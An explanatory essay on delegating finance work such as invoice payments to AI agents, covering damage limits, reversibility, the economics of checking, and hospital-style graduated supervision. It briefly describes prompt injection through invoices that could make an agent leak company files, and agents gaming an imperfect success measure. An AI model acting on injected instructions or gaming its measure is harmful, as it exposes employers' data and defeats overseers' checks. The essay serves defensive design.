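# Delegating Work to AI Systems So That Mistakes Are Safe and Recoverable

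## What it means to give an AI system work whose mistakes can be undone

Delegation means giving a task to someone or something else while remaining answerable for the result. If a head of accounts asks a clerk to pay the month's bills and the clerk pays the wrong company, the head of accounts still has to explain the mistake and get the money back. Organisations expect mistakes in delegated work and deal with them largely by setting terms, such as what the clerk may sign, up to what amount, and who checks the payment before the money leaves. Managers now give some of the same work to AI systems, and they can also set terms that keep mistakes small, or let someone catch them in time or undo them.

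Most of these systems are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and can act on files, accounts or other software. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats this until it has finished or needs a person's input. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again. Anthropic divides such an agent into a model that supplies the reasoning, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the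 tools the agent can use, and the environment of files and systems it can reach. A manager can seldom change the model but can change most of the rest through settings. For example, an agent without access to the expense software can read a receipt but cannot file it.

In late 2026, AI agents fill in online forms, update customer records and draft summaries, which are among the uses OpenAI lists for its model GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest agents can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, based on measurements by the evaluation group METR. Agents do less well when the work calls for judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

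An assignment consists of a task and its terms, which set out what the agent may access or change, what it must deliver, and who checks the work and when. The terms matter because delegation transfers authority as well as work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into parts on this basis. It says the person delegating should set the exact level of autonomy when making the assignment, from a narrow task with a strict specification to an open-ended one where the agent sets its own sub-goals.

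### One batch of invoices, four assignments

Suppose a company receives 400 supplier invoices a month. Of these, 300 are for $500 or less, and 20 are in dispute because the goods arrived damaged or the price differs from the order. The finance manager can give an agent the job of handling these invoices in at least four ways.

The agent can read the file on each disputed invoice, including the order, the delivery note and the emails, and write a page about the dispute. The manager then decides whether to pay in full, pay part or refuse. This is research for a decision, an assignment in which the AI gathers or analyses information and a person decides.

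The agent could instead draft an approval memo for every invoice, giving the supplier, the amount and the matching order. No invoice is paid until the manager signs its memo. We can call an assignment a draft for review when the AI's work has no effect until a person approves it.

The manager can also let the agent schedule payments itself, but only to suppliers already on file, and only up to $500 a payment and $5,000 a day. Each payment waits in a queue for one day, and the manager can cancel it during that time. Finally, the manager can let the agent release payments directly and check the ledger himself or herself at the end of the month.

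The agent does much the same reading in every case. Suppose it misreads a bill for $1,150 as $11,500. In a summary or memo, the result is a wrong figure on a page. With the $500 limit, the bill never enters the payment queue. If the agent releases payments directly, the supplier is overpaid by $10,350, and the manager may not find out until weeks later.

These versions are less distinct than they look. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, observes that once a company connects an agent to its systems, the difference between advice and action can depend on permissions or interface defaults. If the accounting software issues a payment for any memo left unopened for three days, the manager is no longer reviewing drafts, whatever the procedure is called.

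A manager can also move deliberately from one version to another. An article in Fortune (2026) contrasts treating an agent as a tool, which performs a limited task on command, with treating it as an intern, whose work the manager checks closely and corrects while gradually expanding what it may do. Graduated responsibility means widening what someone may do unsupervised as their record of good work grows, and narrowing it after failures. Here, the agent might write memos for several months before it schedules its first payment.

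### Five properties of an assignment

How much a mistake costs depends on five things, which the manager can estimate beforehand, if only roughly, and can partly change.

The likelihood of error, meaning the chance that the agent gets a given piece of work wrong, varies a good deal within one job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Matching an invoice to an order is close to the kind of task that software can check, while weighing a supplier's excuse for a late delivery takes judgement. Clearer instructions and cleaner records should lower the likelihood of error, but managers should not expect it to reach zero.

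The damage limit is the most damage an assignment can do if it goes wrong. With 300 invoices, an agent that obeys a cap of $500 per payment can still misdirect $150,000. The daily total of $5,000 lowers the limit, but the agent could still misdirect $50,000 if nobody checks for ten working days. The limit is not always a sum of money. Invoices come from outsiders, and Anthropic warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent has to process. An agent assigned only to summarise disputes could leak the company's files if it can also read the shared drive and send email, so its damage limit includes everything it can reach.

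Reversibility is how completely, quickly and cheaply someone can undo the effects of a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues class executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Payments fall somewhere in between, depending on the error. A regular supplier who is paid twice will probably credit the extra payment against the next bill, but a fraudster who sent a fake invoice will not return the money.

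Work varies in how much time and skill it takes to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, describes software as easy to check because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Handling invoices involves both easy and hard checks. Comparing an amount with an order takes seconds, but finding out what a summary of a dispute has left out means reading the file, which is most of the work the manager hoped to save.

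Another property is how long an error takes to show. An underpaid supplier will call within days, but an overpaid one may keep quiet until someone reconciles the accounts. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, including counterparts to the other four properties but nothing quite like this one. They do, however, treat monitoring as a separate choice. The time an error takes to show deserves its own place because reversibility helps only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone, so a one-day hold gives no protection against a mistake that takes a month to notice.

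For the four versions of the invoice job, the properties other than likelihood of error (which depends more on the invoice than on the terms) look roughly like this:

| Assignment | Damage limit | Undoing a mistake | Checking | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of disputes; manager decides | The worst decision a bad summary could lead to, plus any leak | Easy for the summary; depends on the decision after that | Reading the file behind each summary | Often when the supplier reacts |
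| Memos for signature | The value of all wrong memos that get a signature | Rewrite before signing; afterwards, reclaim the money | Comparing 400 memos with invoices and orders | At review, or when someone reconciles the accounts |
| Small payments, held for a day | $5,000 for each day that nobody looks | Cancel within the day; afterwards, reclaim the money | Reading the day's queue | In the queue, if someone reads it |
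| Direct release | Whatever the bank account and its own limits allow | Reclaim the money | Going through the ledger afterwards | Month's end, or a complaint |

### Preventing, catching and recovering

People often speak of making an agent "safe" without saying whether they mean preventing errors, catching them before they take effect, or recovering from them by repairing the damage. Anthropic's permission settings illustrate all three, since a user can block each kind of action, require approval for it, or always allow it. An agent that cannot edit suppliers' bank details will not corrupt them. If edits need approval, a person may catch a wrong one. If edits are always allowed, the company should keep a copy of the old details so that it can restore them.

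An approval step, such as the signature on a memo, is a point at which an agent must stop until a person agrees. The one-day hold is also meant to catch errors, but it has the opposite result when nobody is paying attention. If the manager falls ill, for example, unsigned memos stay unpaid, while queued payments go out.

Auditors sort controls a little differently. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which discover and correct it afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally the most cost-efficient use of resources, and adds that the value of a detective control depends on how promptly the correction follows. Its examples for improper payments include a supervisor's approval before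 the payment and recovery audits after it. The approval counts as preventive because the unwanted event is the bad payment, even though it does nothing to stop an agent from writing a bad memo. So someone who hears that a firm has "preventive controls" on its agent cannot tell whether the agent makes few mistakes or the firm relies on an overworked manager to catch them.

Confusing these aims matters because money spent on one may do nothing for another. A better model makes fewer errors but does not change the bank's procedure for recalling a payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an audit of 63 publicly visible artifacts of agent systems, found that activity records and controls on tools were far easier to inspect than recovery or the placement of checkpoints. The audit cannot show that recovery features are absent, because vendors may have some that they do not publish. But logging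 a payment to the wrong account does not recover the money, so a manager who is offered logs should ask what happens after a mistake is recorded.

### How drafts and research do harm

Reviewing drafts prevents only the errors that the reviewer catches. The detection rate is the share of errors that a check finds. If eight of the 400 memos are wrong and the manager's detection rate is 75 per cent, two wrong payments go out with the manager's signature. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, lowers the detection rate. So does approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval.

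The reviewer also needs the right information. If a memo contains only the agent's reading of an invoice, the manager can check little beyond the arithmetic, so the original invoice has to be included. Asking for fewer approvals can leave the reviewer with even less to check. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so its coding product offers a mode in which the user approves the whole plan at the start and can still step in later. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. For example, a manager who agrees to "pay all matched invoices under $500" has not seen the account number on any of them. The review proposes measuring oversight by detection, time, workload and recovery, rather than assuming that an approval button is enough.

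When an agent does research for a decision, its mistakes can cause harm through what the person does next, even if the agent changes nothing itself. Suppose its summary of a dispute with a supplier omits an email in which the manager's colleague accepted the higher price. The manager refuses to pay, and the supplier, the only one that makes a particular part, closes the account. Correcting the summary takes a minute but does not bring the supplier back.

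In *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay for managers on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recommend that AI agents in customer service prepare concise briefs and that people resolve unusual cases, especially those with legal or financial consequences. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the decisions that are hardest to reverse depend on the AI's briefs. A manager can compensate by making those decisions easier to reverse, for instance by withholding the disputed part of a payment and asking the supplier to comment before refusing to pay it.

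### What different kinds of evidence can show

If we know the error rates and costs, we can use theory to calculate when delegating with a check is worthwhile. Decades of practice with junior staff show which arrangements organisations have found tolerable, but some of these persist out of habit, and AI agents differ from trainees in important ways.

Tests that give agents set tasks and count the failures mainly measure the likelihood of error. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours, but that estimate is for a 50 per cent success rate in a setting without users or real consequences. Such figures also go out of date quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Controlled experiments are better suited to measuring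 the detection rate, because a researcher can plant errors and vary the form of review to see what difference it makes, though the participants usually have less to lose than a finance manager.

Anthropic used an AI model to classify 998,481 individual actions taken in real use by agents built on its models. The model classified 0.8 per cent of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, but the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and it had no access to any later review in a customer's own systems. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, so the irreversible share may be quite different for payments.

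Case reports trace a single failure from the mistake to the loss, so they are the best source on what limited the damage or failed to limit it. They can't be used to estimate how often mistakes lead to losses, because mistakes that are quickly reversed, such as a wrong payment cancelled the same morning, are rarely written up. Product documentation and regulations establish which safeguards exist or are required by law. Other kinds of evidence are needed to establish whether a manager has switched those safeguards on and whether they work under pressure.

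## Theory of when delegating and checking pays

A check costs money on every item, including those the agent got right. Whether it pays therefore depends on how often the agent is wrong, what share of its errors the check finds, and how much an uncaught error costs. A smaller version of the invoice job shows how these quantities interact. All its dollar figures, error rates and detection rates are invented.

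### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and each error costs the company $400. Without a check, the expected loss is 5 × $400 = $2,000. If a clerk reviews every invoice for $4 each and catches 60 per cent of the errors, the review costs $400 and the two missed errors cost $800. The total is $1,200, so the review saves the company $800.

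Next, the company holds each payment for a day before sending it. Suppose staff find 75 per cent of the errors that reach this stage, and undoing each error they find costs $20.

| Arrangement | Review | Undoing errors | Errors that get through | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $0 | 5 × $400 | $2,000 |
| Review | $400 | $0 | 2 × $400 | $1,200 |
| Review and hold | $400 | 1.5 × $20 | 0.5 × $400 | $630 |
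| Hold alone | $0 | 3.75 × $20 | 1.25 × $400 | $575 |

Once the hold exists, the company spends $400 on review to save $345. An error that reaches the queue now costs $115 on average (three quarters of the time $20, one quarter of the time $400), down from $400. Reviewing one invoice prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 errors, which is worth $12 without the hold and $3.45 with it. In general, reviewing items one by one pays if it costs less per item than the error rate times the detection rate times the cost of an error that gets past the reviewer. Making errors cheaper to undo lowers the cost of those errors and therefore makes review less valuable.

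The $575 doesn't include the time spent watching the queue. *When Agents Act Unwatched* makes the general point that less supervision moves the work of checking to other points, such as setting the agent's authority beforehand and repairing its effects afterwards. If the bank's software flags errors such as duplicate payments, the hold takes little of that time. If someone has to read every invoice in the queue, the company has mostly moved the review to the next day and should count that time.

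### One possible large error

So far every error has cost the same. Suppose each batch also carries a small chance that the agent accepts a forged invoice for $50,000, nobody spots it in the queue, and the company never gets the money back. If that chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost of the hold alone rises by $500 to $1,075. Most batches still cost about $575, but roughly one in a hundred costs more than $50,000. A company that runs one batch a month has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one such loss within five years, and a small company might not survive it.

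The manager could bring back the review, which we assume catches forgeries at the same 60 per cent rate. Or the manager could set a damage limit by barring the agent from paying any invoice above $2,000 and having a clerk telephone the supplier about each larger one. Suppose a batch has four of these larger invoices, each call costs $15, and a call always exposes a forgery.

| Arrangement | Expected cost if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | Largest loss on one payment by the agent |
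|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold alone | $625 | $1,075 | $3,075 | $50,000 |
| Hold and review | $650 | $830 | $1,630 | $50,000 |
| Hold and $2,000 cap | $635 | $635 | $635 | $2,000 |

Few companies have seen enough large forgeries to know which column applies to them. The expected cost of the first two arrangements depends heavily on that guess, while the cost of the cap does not. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the company has paid $10 a batch for protection against a $50,000 loss, which seems a reasonable premium. Like the earlier $500 cap, this one also needs a limit on the daily total.

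### A worker who chooses how hard to check

These sums treat the amount of checking as something the manager sets. In practice the clerk decides how closely to look. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this as two choices by a worker who has access to an AI system. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and s, the effort that goes into checking what comes back. Both run from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The probability that the finished task is right is then

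p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

Here p_w is the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand, p_a is the AI's chance, and φ(s) is the detection rate at effort s. The terms cover the three routes to a correct result: the worker does the task and succeeds, the AI does it and succeeds, or the AI fails but the worker notices and then gets it right.

In their main example, Huang and colleagues set the probability of success at 0.75 for the worker by hand (p_w) and 0.65 for the AI without checking (p_a). If the worker finds 80 per cent of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the probability of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.86. Workers can therefore do better by delegating to an AI less accurate than themselves, provided they check its work well enough. With these numbers, the worker has to find at least 38 per cent of the errors for delegation to match working by hand.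 Even a perfect check reaches only 0.91, because the worker fails on a quarter of the redone tasks.

The expected cost of this way of working is

cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The last term is the cost of redoing tasks after finding an error. Huang and colleagues generally assume that each further bit of checking costs more and finds less, since people start with the errors that are easy to see.

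The worker and the employer both weigh success and failure against this cost, but with different weights. In the example, success is worth 8 units to the worker and 14 to the employer, and failure loses them 6 and 12 units respectively. The employer also bears only 30 per cent of the worker's effort. If a task takes the worker 2 units of effort by hand and the AI costs nothing to run, their payoffs are as follows.

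| Way of working | Success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Unchecked delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegation with a skilled check | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The skilled checker in the bottom row finds 59 per cent of errors, which is as much checking as is worth that worker's effort. The worker and the employer want the same thing in this case, but their interests differ when the worker is bad at checking. A worker who finds very few errors even with great effort will sensibly not check at all, and will prefer unchecked delegation to working by hand. That worker gains 0.6 units and the employer loses 2. This can happen even if the worker is not lazy and does not overtrust the AI, because the worker gets most of the benefit of the saved effort while the employer bears most of the losses from the resulting failures.

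### Sudden changes, and better AI

For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d. A sloping straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. The worker therefore ends up in one of three regimes (manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation), and a small change in skill or in the AI can move the worker between them. In the example, a poor checker delegates everything if the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort by hand, and nothing if it takes less. Of two nearly identical workers on either side of that threshold, one succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent.

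Huang and colleagues suggest that this explains reports that accountability in AI-assisted work breaks down abruptly. But the abruptness depends on the straight-line assumption. When they add a cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work, and averaging over easy and hard tasks blurs the boundaries further. A manager should probably expect sudden changes in how one clerk handles one kind of invoice, and more gradual changes in the department's figures. The conflict of interest remains in every variation they try.

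A more accurate AI can make the outcome worse. Suppose a worker is poor at checking the AI's output, and a task takes 1 unit of effort by hand. When the AI is 65 per cent accurate, the worker delegates without checking only if the manual effort exceeds 1.4 units, so they do this task by hand. If accuracy rises to 70 per cent, that threshold falls to 0.7 units and the worker delegates the task without checking. The success rate then falls from 75 to 70 per cent, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

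Workers who already delegate and check will also check less as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find. If the AI's accuracy rises to 90 per cent, the skilled checker from the table puts in less effort and finds 23 per cent of the errors instead of 59, but success still rises from 80 to 92 per cent. Less checking is therefore not bad in itself, but it becomes dangerous when the few remaining errors include very damaging ones. This model can't represent that danger because it treats all failures as equally bad.

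Employers can try to change the incentives. Huang and colleagues find that passing some of the employer's gain from success to the worker helps with some workers and backfires with others, partly because the employer has less left to gain. Paying for checking works better in their example if the employer can observe it, but that condition is hard to meet. A finance manager can mostly observe how long a clerk spends on a page and whether the clerk has ticked a box, and the clerk can spend the time and tick the box without finding any errors.

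The same divergence may exist between companies and everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. As the gap widens, it becomes profitable for a company to deploy unverified agents, because others bear part of the harm. For instance, when a supplier has to lay off staff over a missing payment, the customer does not count that loss. The argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect remains an open question.

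### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about a set of possible projects, and the subordinate recommends one. If the superior has learned enough, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves the recommendation, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. By this reckoning, a manager who studies 20 of 100 memos recommending invoice payments and signs the rest without studying them has formal authority over all 100 payments but real authority over only 20.

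In this model, rubber-stamping is reasonable when the superior lacks information, and it does little harm as long as she and the subordinate want roughly the same thing. Aghion and Tirole show that it becomes more common when a decision is urgent and when the superior has more subordinates, since she can spend less time on each. An AI agent that can write 400 memos in an afternoon overloads a manager much as many new subordinates would.

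They also find an advantage in the loss of control. Subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect their superior to overrule them less often, so a firm can gain by keeping its managers somewhat overloaded. This probably does not carry over to AI agents. Rejecting an agent's memo yesterday does not make it work less carefully on today's. The manager still saves time, but the gain in initiative that helps offset the loss of control among people largely disappears. The risk of conflicting aims remains. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent trained on an imperfect measure of success may score well on that measure while defeating its purpose.

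Having an agent research a decision can shift real authority even further, because the agent shapes the choice before the manager sees it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in decision support, extends Aghion and Tirole's distinction to systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs. Suppose an agent summarises a dispute over damaged goods and gives the manager two options, paying in full or refusing to pay. The agent has left out the option of paying for only the undamaged part, and the manager may never notice.

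Aghion and Tirole describe two arrangements that help a superior who cannot study everything. One is contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can later reverse the decision at some cost. She does so only when the decision is bad enough to justify that cost. The one-day hold works this way. If cancelling a payment costs $20, the company will rightly let a $15 overpayment stand.

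The other, which they mention in a footnote, is to withhold approval until the subordinate discloses evidence that rules out a harmful option. The superior does not need to know which project is best, but she must be able to verify the evidence. For invoices, the manager could refuse to sign any memo that lacks a link to the supplier's bank details on file, even if the memo says "bank details verified." *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem* (Bradshaw, 2026) similarly advises practitioners to ask for evidence that an agent cannot produce simply by asserting it.

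### Sorting tasks by their attributes

A manager without figures for these formulas can still sort tasks by their attributes. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, lists eleven, most of which correspond to something in the formulas. Complexity and uncertainty affect the error rate. Criticality is how much a failure would matter. Verifiability and subjectivity determine how much work a check takes and whether there is a right answer to check against, and reversibility determines how hard a mistake is to undo. Contextuality, or how much background and sensitive information the task requires, affects how much the agent could leak. Duration, cost and resource requirements are part of the expense of delegating at all, and constraints are the legal, ethical and operational limits on how the agent may do the work.

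Tomašev and colleagues derive several rules from these attributes. One, which they call contract-first decomposition, is that nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective or takes too much work to verify, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until each has a suitable check. For example, a manager could split a summary of a dispute into a list of every email with its date, a comparison of the quantities ordered and delivered, and a recommendation. A clerk can compare the list with the mailbox and the quantities with the delivery note. The recommendation is still hard to check, so under this rule the manager should probably write it. Even if each piece is correct, the agent may have misunderstood what the dispute is about.

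Specifying, negotiating and verifying a task also takes time and effort, which for small, routine jobs can exceed the value of the work. The framework therefore exempts tasks below a certain threshold from its full procedure. When a task above the threshold fails, the system can reassign it automatically if the effects are easy to undo. If the task is critical and its effects cannot be undone, the system should stop or call a person. The framework also uses graduated responsibility, with caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for agents with a poor record or no record.

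These are sensible rules, but Tomašev and colleagues neither test them nor weight the attributes. A manager therefore cannot tell from the list whether to delegate a task that is easy to reverse but hard to verify, such as tagging old correspondence by subject. The invoice calculation partly answers this by showing that easy reversal can replace checking if errors are noticed in time.

### Known error rates

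The calculations so far assume that the manager knows the error rate, and misjudging it slightly can reverse the result. With the one-day hold in place, review pays only if the agent gets more than 5.8 per cent of invoices wrong, so a manager who assumes 5 per cent when the true rate is 6 per cent would wrongly decide against review.

Testing an agent in advance has limits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take, and that thoroughly testing multi-step work costs more than most companies can afford. This is less of a problem for a narrow job such as matching invoices to orders, which a company can test on last year's files. An agent's record can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, a clean record on invoices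 under $500 is weak evidence that an agent will handle contested invoices well.

A company's error records leave out the errors that nobody found. Suppose the agent gets 8 per cent of invoices wrong and the clerk finds 60 per cent of those errors. The log then shows an error rate of 4.8 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the manager cancels a review that was saving about $150 a batch.

Detection rates are at least as hard to estimate. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as a success if it agreed with experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 17 X-rays (45 per cent) alone and 15 (39 per cent) with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded on 14 (37 per cent). They infer from this that the clinician detected about 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on the one-X-ray difference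 between the clinician with the AI's help and the AI alone. They also left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct answer from the AI, because their formula has no term for false alarms. The exercise shows how to fit the model to data, as they intended, but doesn't give a reliable detection rate.

### Independent errors

The invoice example spreads the errors evenly, five to a batch, but software errors often come in clumps. Suppose the agent makes no errors in 19 batches out of 20, then gets every invoice wrong in the twentieth because an update has changed how it reads decimal points. The average error rate is still 5 per cent and the expected loss without checks is still $2,000 a batch, but the bad batch costs $40,000. Clumped errors are much easier to catch, however. A clerk who reads ten invoices for $40, with the same 60 per cent chance of spotting each error, will almost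 certainly notice a batch that is entirely wrong. With errors spread evenly, the clerk would find one error in about every three batches. A manager who does not know which pattern to expect could combine a small sample with a daily limit.

Two checks may also catch the same errors. The calculation for review and hold together assumed that the queue exposes 75 per cent of the errors left after the review, but the clerk probably removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones. If the clerk finds only errors that would have surfaced in the queue anyway, the two checks together cost $915 instead of $630, and the $400 review reduces other costs by only $60. Huang and colleagues' formula has a similar problem, because it assumes that the worker is as good at redoing the tasks the AI got wrong as at any others. If those tasks are harder for people too, and the worker gets only 40 per cent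 of them right, the success rate with 80 per cent detection is 76 per cent instead of 86, barely better than working by hand.

Some companies will want to use a second AI as the checker because it is much cheaper than a clerk, but there is evidence that AI models' mistakes are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall or come from the same developer. In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent of the questions.

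*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same claims, and reports a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. If two people checking invoices each miss 40 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, 16 per cent of errors would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, 22 per cent would. The second checker still helps, but less than if the misses were independent. The paper adds that the overlap may be larger when one model judges another's writing, which is the usual situation in an office.

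### Errors that a reviewer can recognise

Huang and colleagues assume that more effort finds more errors. This is false for errors that the reviewer would not recognise at any level of effort. A clerk who detects 60 per cent of errors might miss the other two in five at random, or might catch every wrong total and miss every forged letterhead. If the misses are random, a second clerk of the same ability raises the rate to 84 per cent. If neither clerk can tell a forged letterhead from a real one, the rate stays at 60 per cent even though the company is paying for two clerks.

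Reviewers may not realise which errors they cannot see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. For errors like these, asking people to try harder adds to the work of checking and perhaps to their confidence, but does not help them find more errors.

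The one-day hold does not help with these errors either, since nobody cancels a payment that looks right. A damage limit still caps the loss, because the accounting software can block a payment of $50,000 even if nobody knows the invoice is forged.

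## How junior staff are given responsibility, and where the comparison fails

Managers rarely know a new clerk's error rate either, so they have to decide what work to hand over, and how closely to supervise it, long before they have that figure. Much of the advice on managing AI agents is based on their methods, often without separating those that work for any worker from those that depend on the worker being a person.

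### Entrusting one task at a time

Hospitals have an unusually explicit method for giving junior staff responsibility. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, introduced entrustable professional activities, which are named units of a doctor's work, such as leading a ward round, that a supervisor can hand over one by one. A trainee may be ready for one activity and not another, so each activity gets its own level of supervision. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, a paper on training radiation technologists in Taiwan, uses five levels and subdivides two of them. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the invoice job.

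| Level | Supervision of the trainee | Rough equivalent for an agent handling invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trainee only observes | The agent processes last year's invoices and nobody acts on the results |
| 2a | Trainee and supervisor do the work together | A clerk and the agent go through each invoice together |
| 2b | The trainee works alone while the supervisor stands by | A clerk watches each step and can stop it |
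| 3a | The supervisor is elsewhere and checks everything | The manager compares every memo with its invoice |
| 3b | The supervisor checks key items | The manager checks only amounts and bank details |
| 3c | The supervisor checks key items if needed | The manager checks only the memos that software flags |
| 4 | The trainee works independently | The agent releases payments |
| 5 | The trainee can teach others | The agent checks other agents' work |

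A scale like this makes it easier to notice when supervision has drifted. A manager who means to check every memo but reads only the odd-looking ones has moved from 3a to 3c without deciding to. A limit on damage belongs in the description of the activity, since the levels do not set one. The format ten Cate recommends for that description has a place for it, as it covers the task and its limits, the risks if the trainee fails, the information supervisors will use to judge readiness, and a period after which the permission lapses if the trainee has not practised.

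Before giving a trainee more responsibility, a supervisor should have seen them do the work, but skill alone is not enough. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) draws on 13 publications about how clinical supervisors make this decision and identifies five qualities they look for. The first is capability, which includes knowledge, skill and awareness of what could go wrong. The others are integrity (reporting truthfully and admitting errors), reliability (being thorough and predictable), humility (knowing one's limits and asking for help) and agency (taking initiative for the work, the team and safety). Supervisors care about character because they are predicting what the trainee will do when nobody is there to watch or step in. They also rely on colleagues' reports, the trainee's reputation, and proxies such as the trainee's confidence or year of training.

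How closely a supervisor watches depends on the case as well as the trainee. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student taking the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student see her alone and judge from the student's report whether it went well. If the patient were a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room.

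There is little evidence that this system reduces harm. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 478 studies and found only ten randomised trials. The effects of adopting the system were a main focus in 57 studies, and two assessed trainees by counting their errors. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for when to trust a trainee with a task.

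Supervisors' trust is also only loosely related to skill. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, students whom supervisors trusted to work unsupervised mostly had high skill ratings. But the link was weaker at the two levels where supervisors double-check all findings or only the key ones, which made up around 70 per cent of the decisions. Among students whose written documentation supervisors would check in full, 41 per cent had ratings at or near advanced. Hospitals have found a workable way to organise trust, but a manager who copies it should not expect the levels to reflect skill precisely.

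### A trial of closer supervision

Many hospitals assume that more supervision means fewer errors. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, tested this in a nine-month randomised trial covering 1,259 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for a team's patients, each provided standard and closer supervision in random order. Under standard supervision, the attending saw new admissions with the residents (doctors in training) and discussed existing patients with them later in the day. Under closer supervision, the attending also joined the morning rounds on existing patients.

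According to the trial's registration on MedPath, five research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy reports for errors, and four physicians who did not know which arrangement was in force classified what the nurses found. There were 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision (95 per cent confidence interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 under closer supervision (76.9 to 104.0), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .21). Physician's Weekly's *Effects of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision* reports that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ either.

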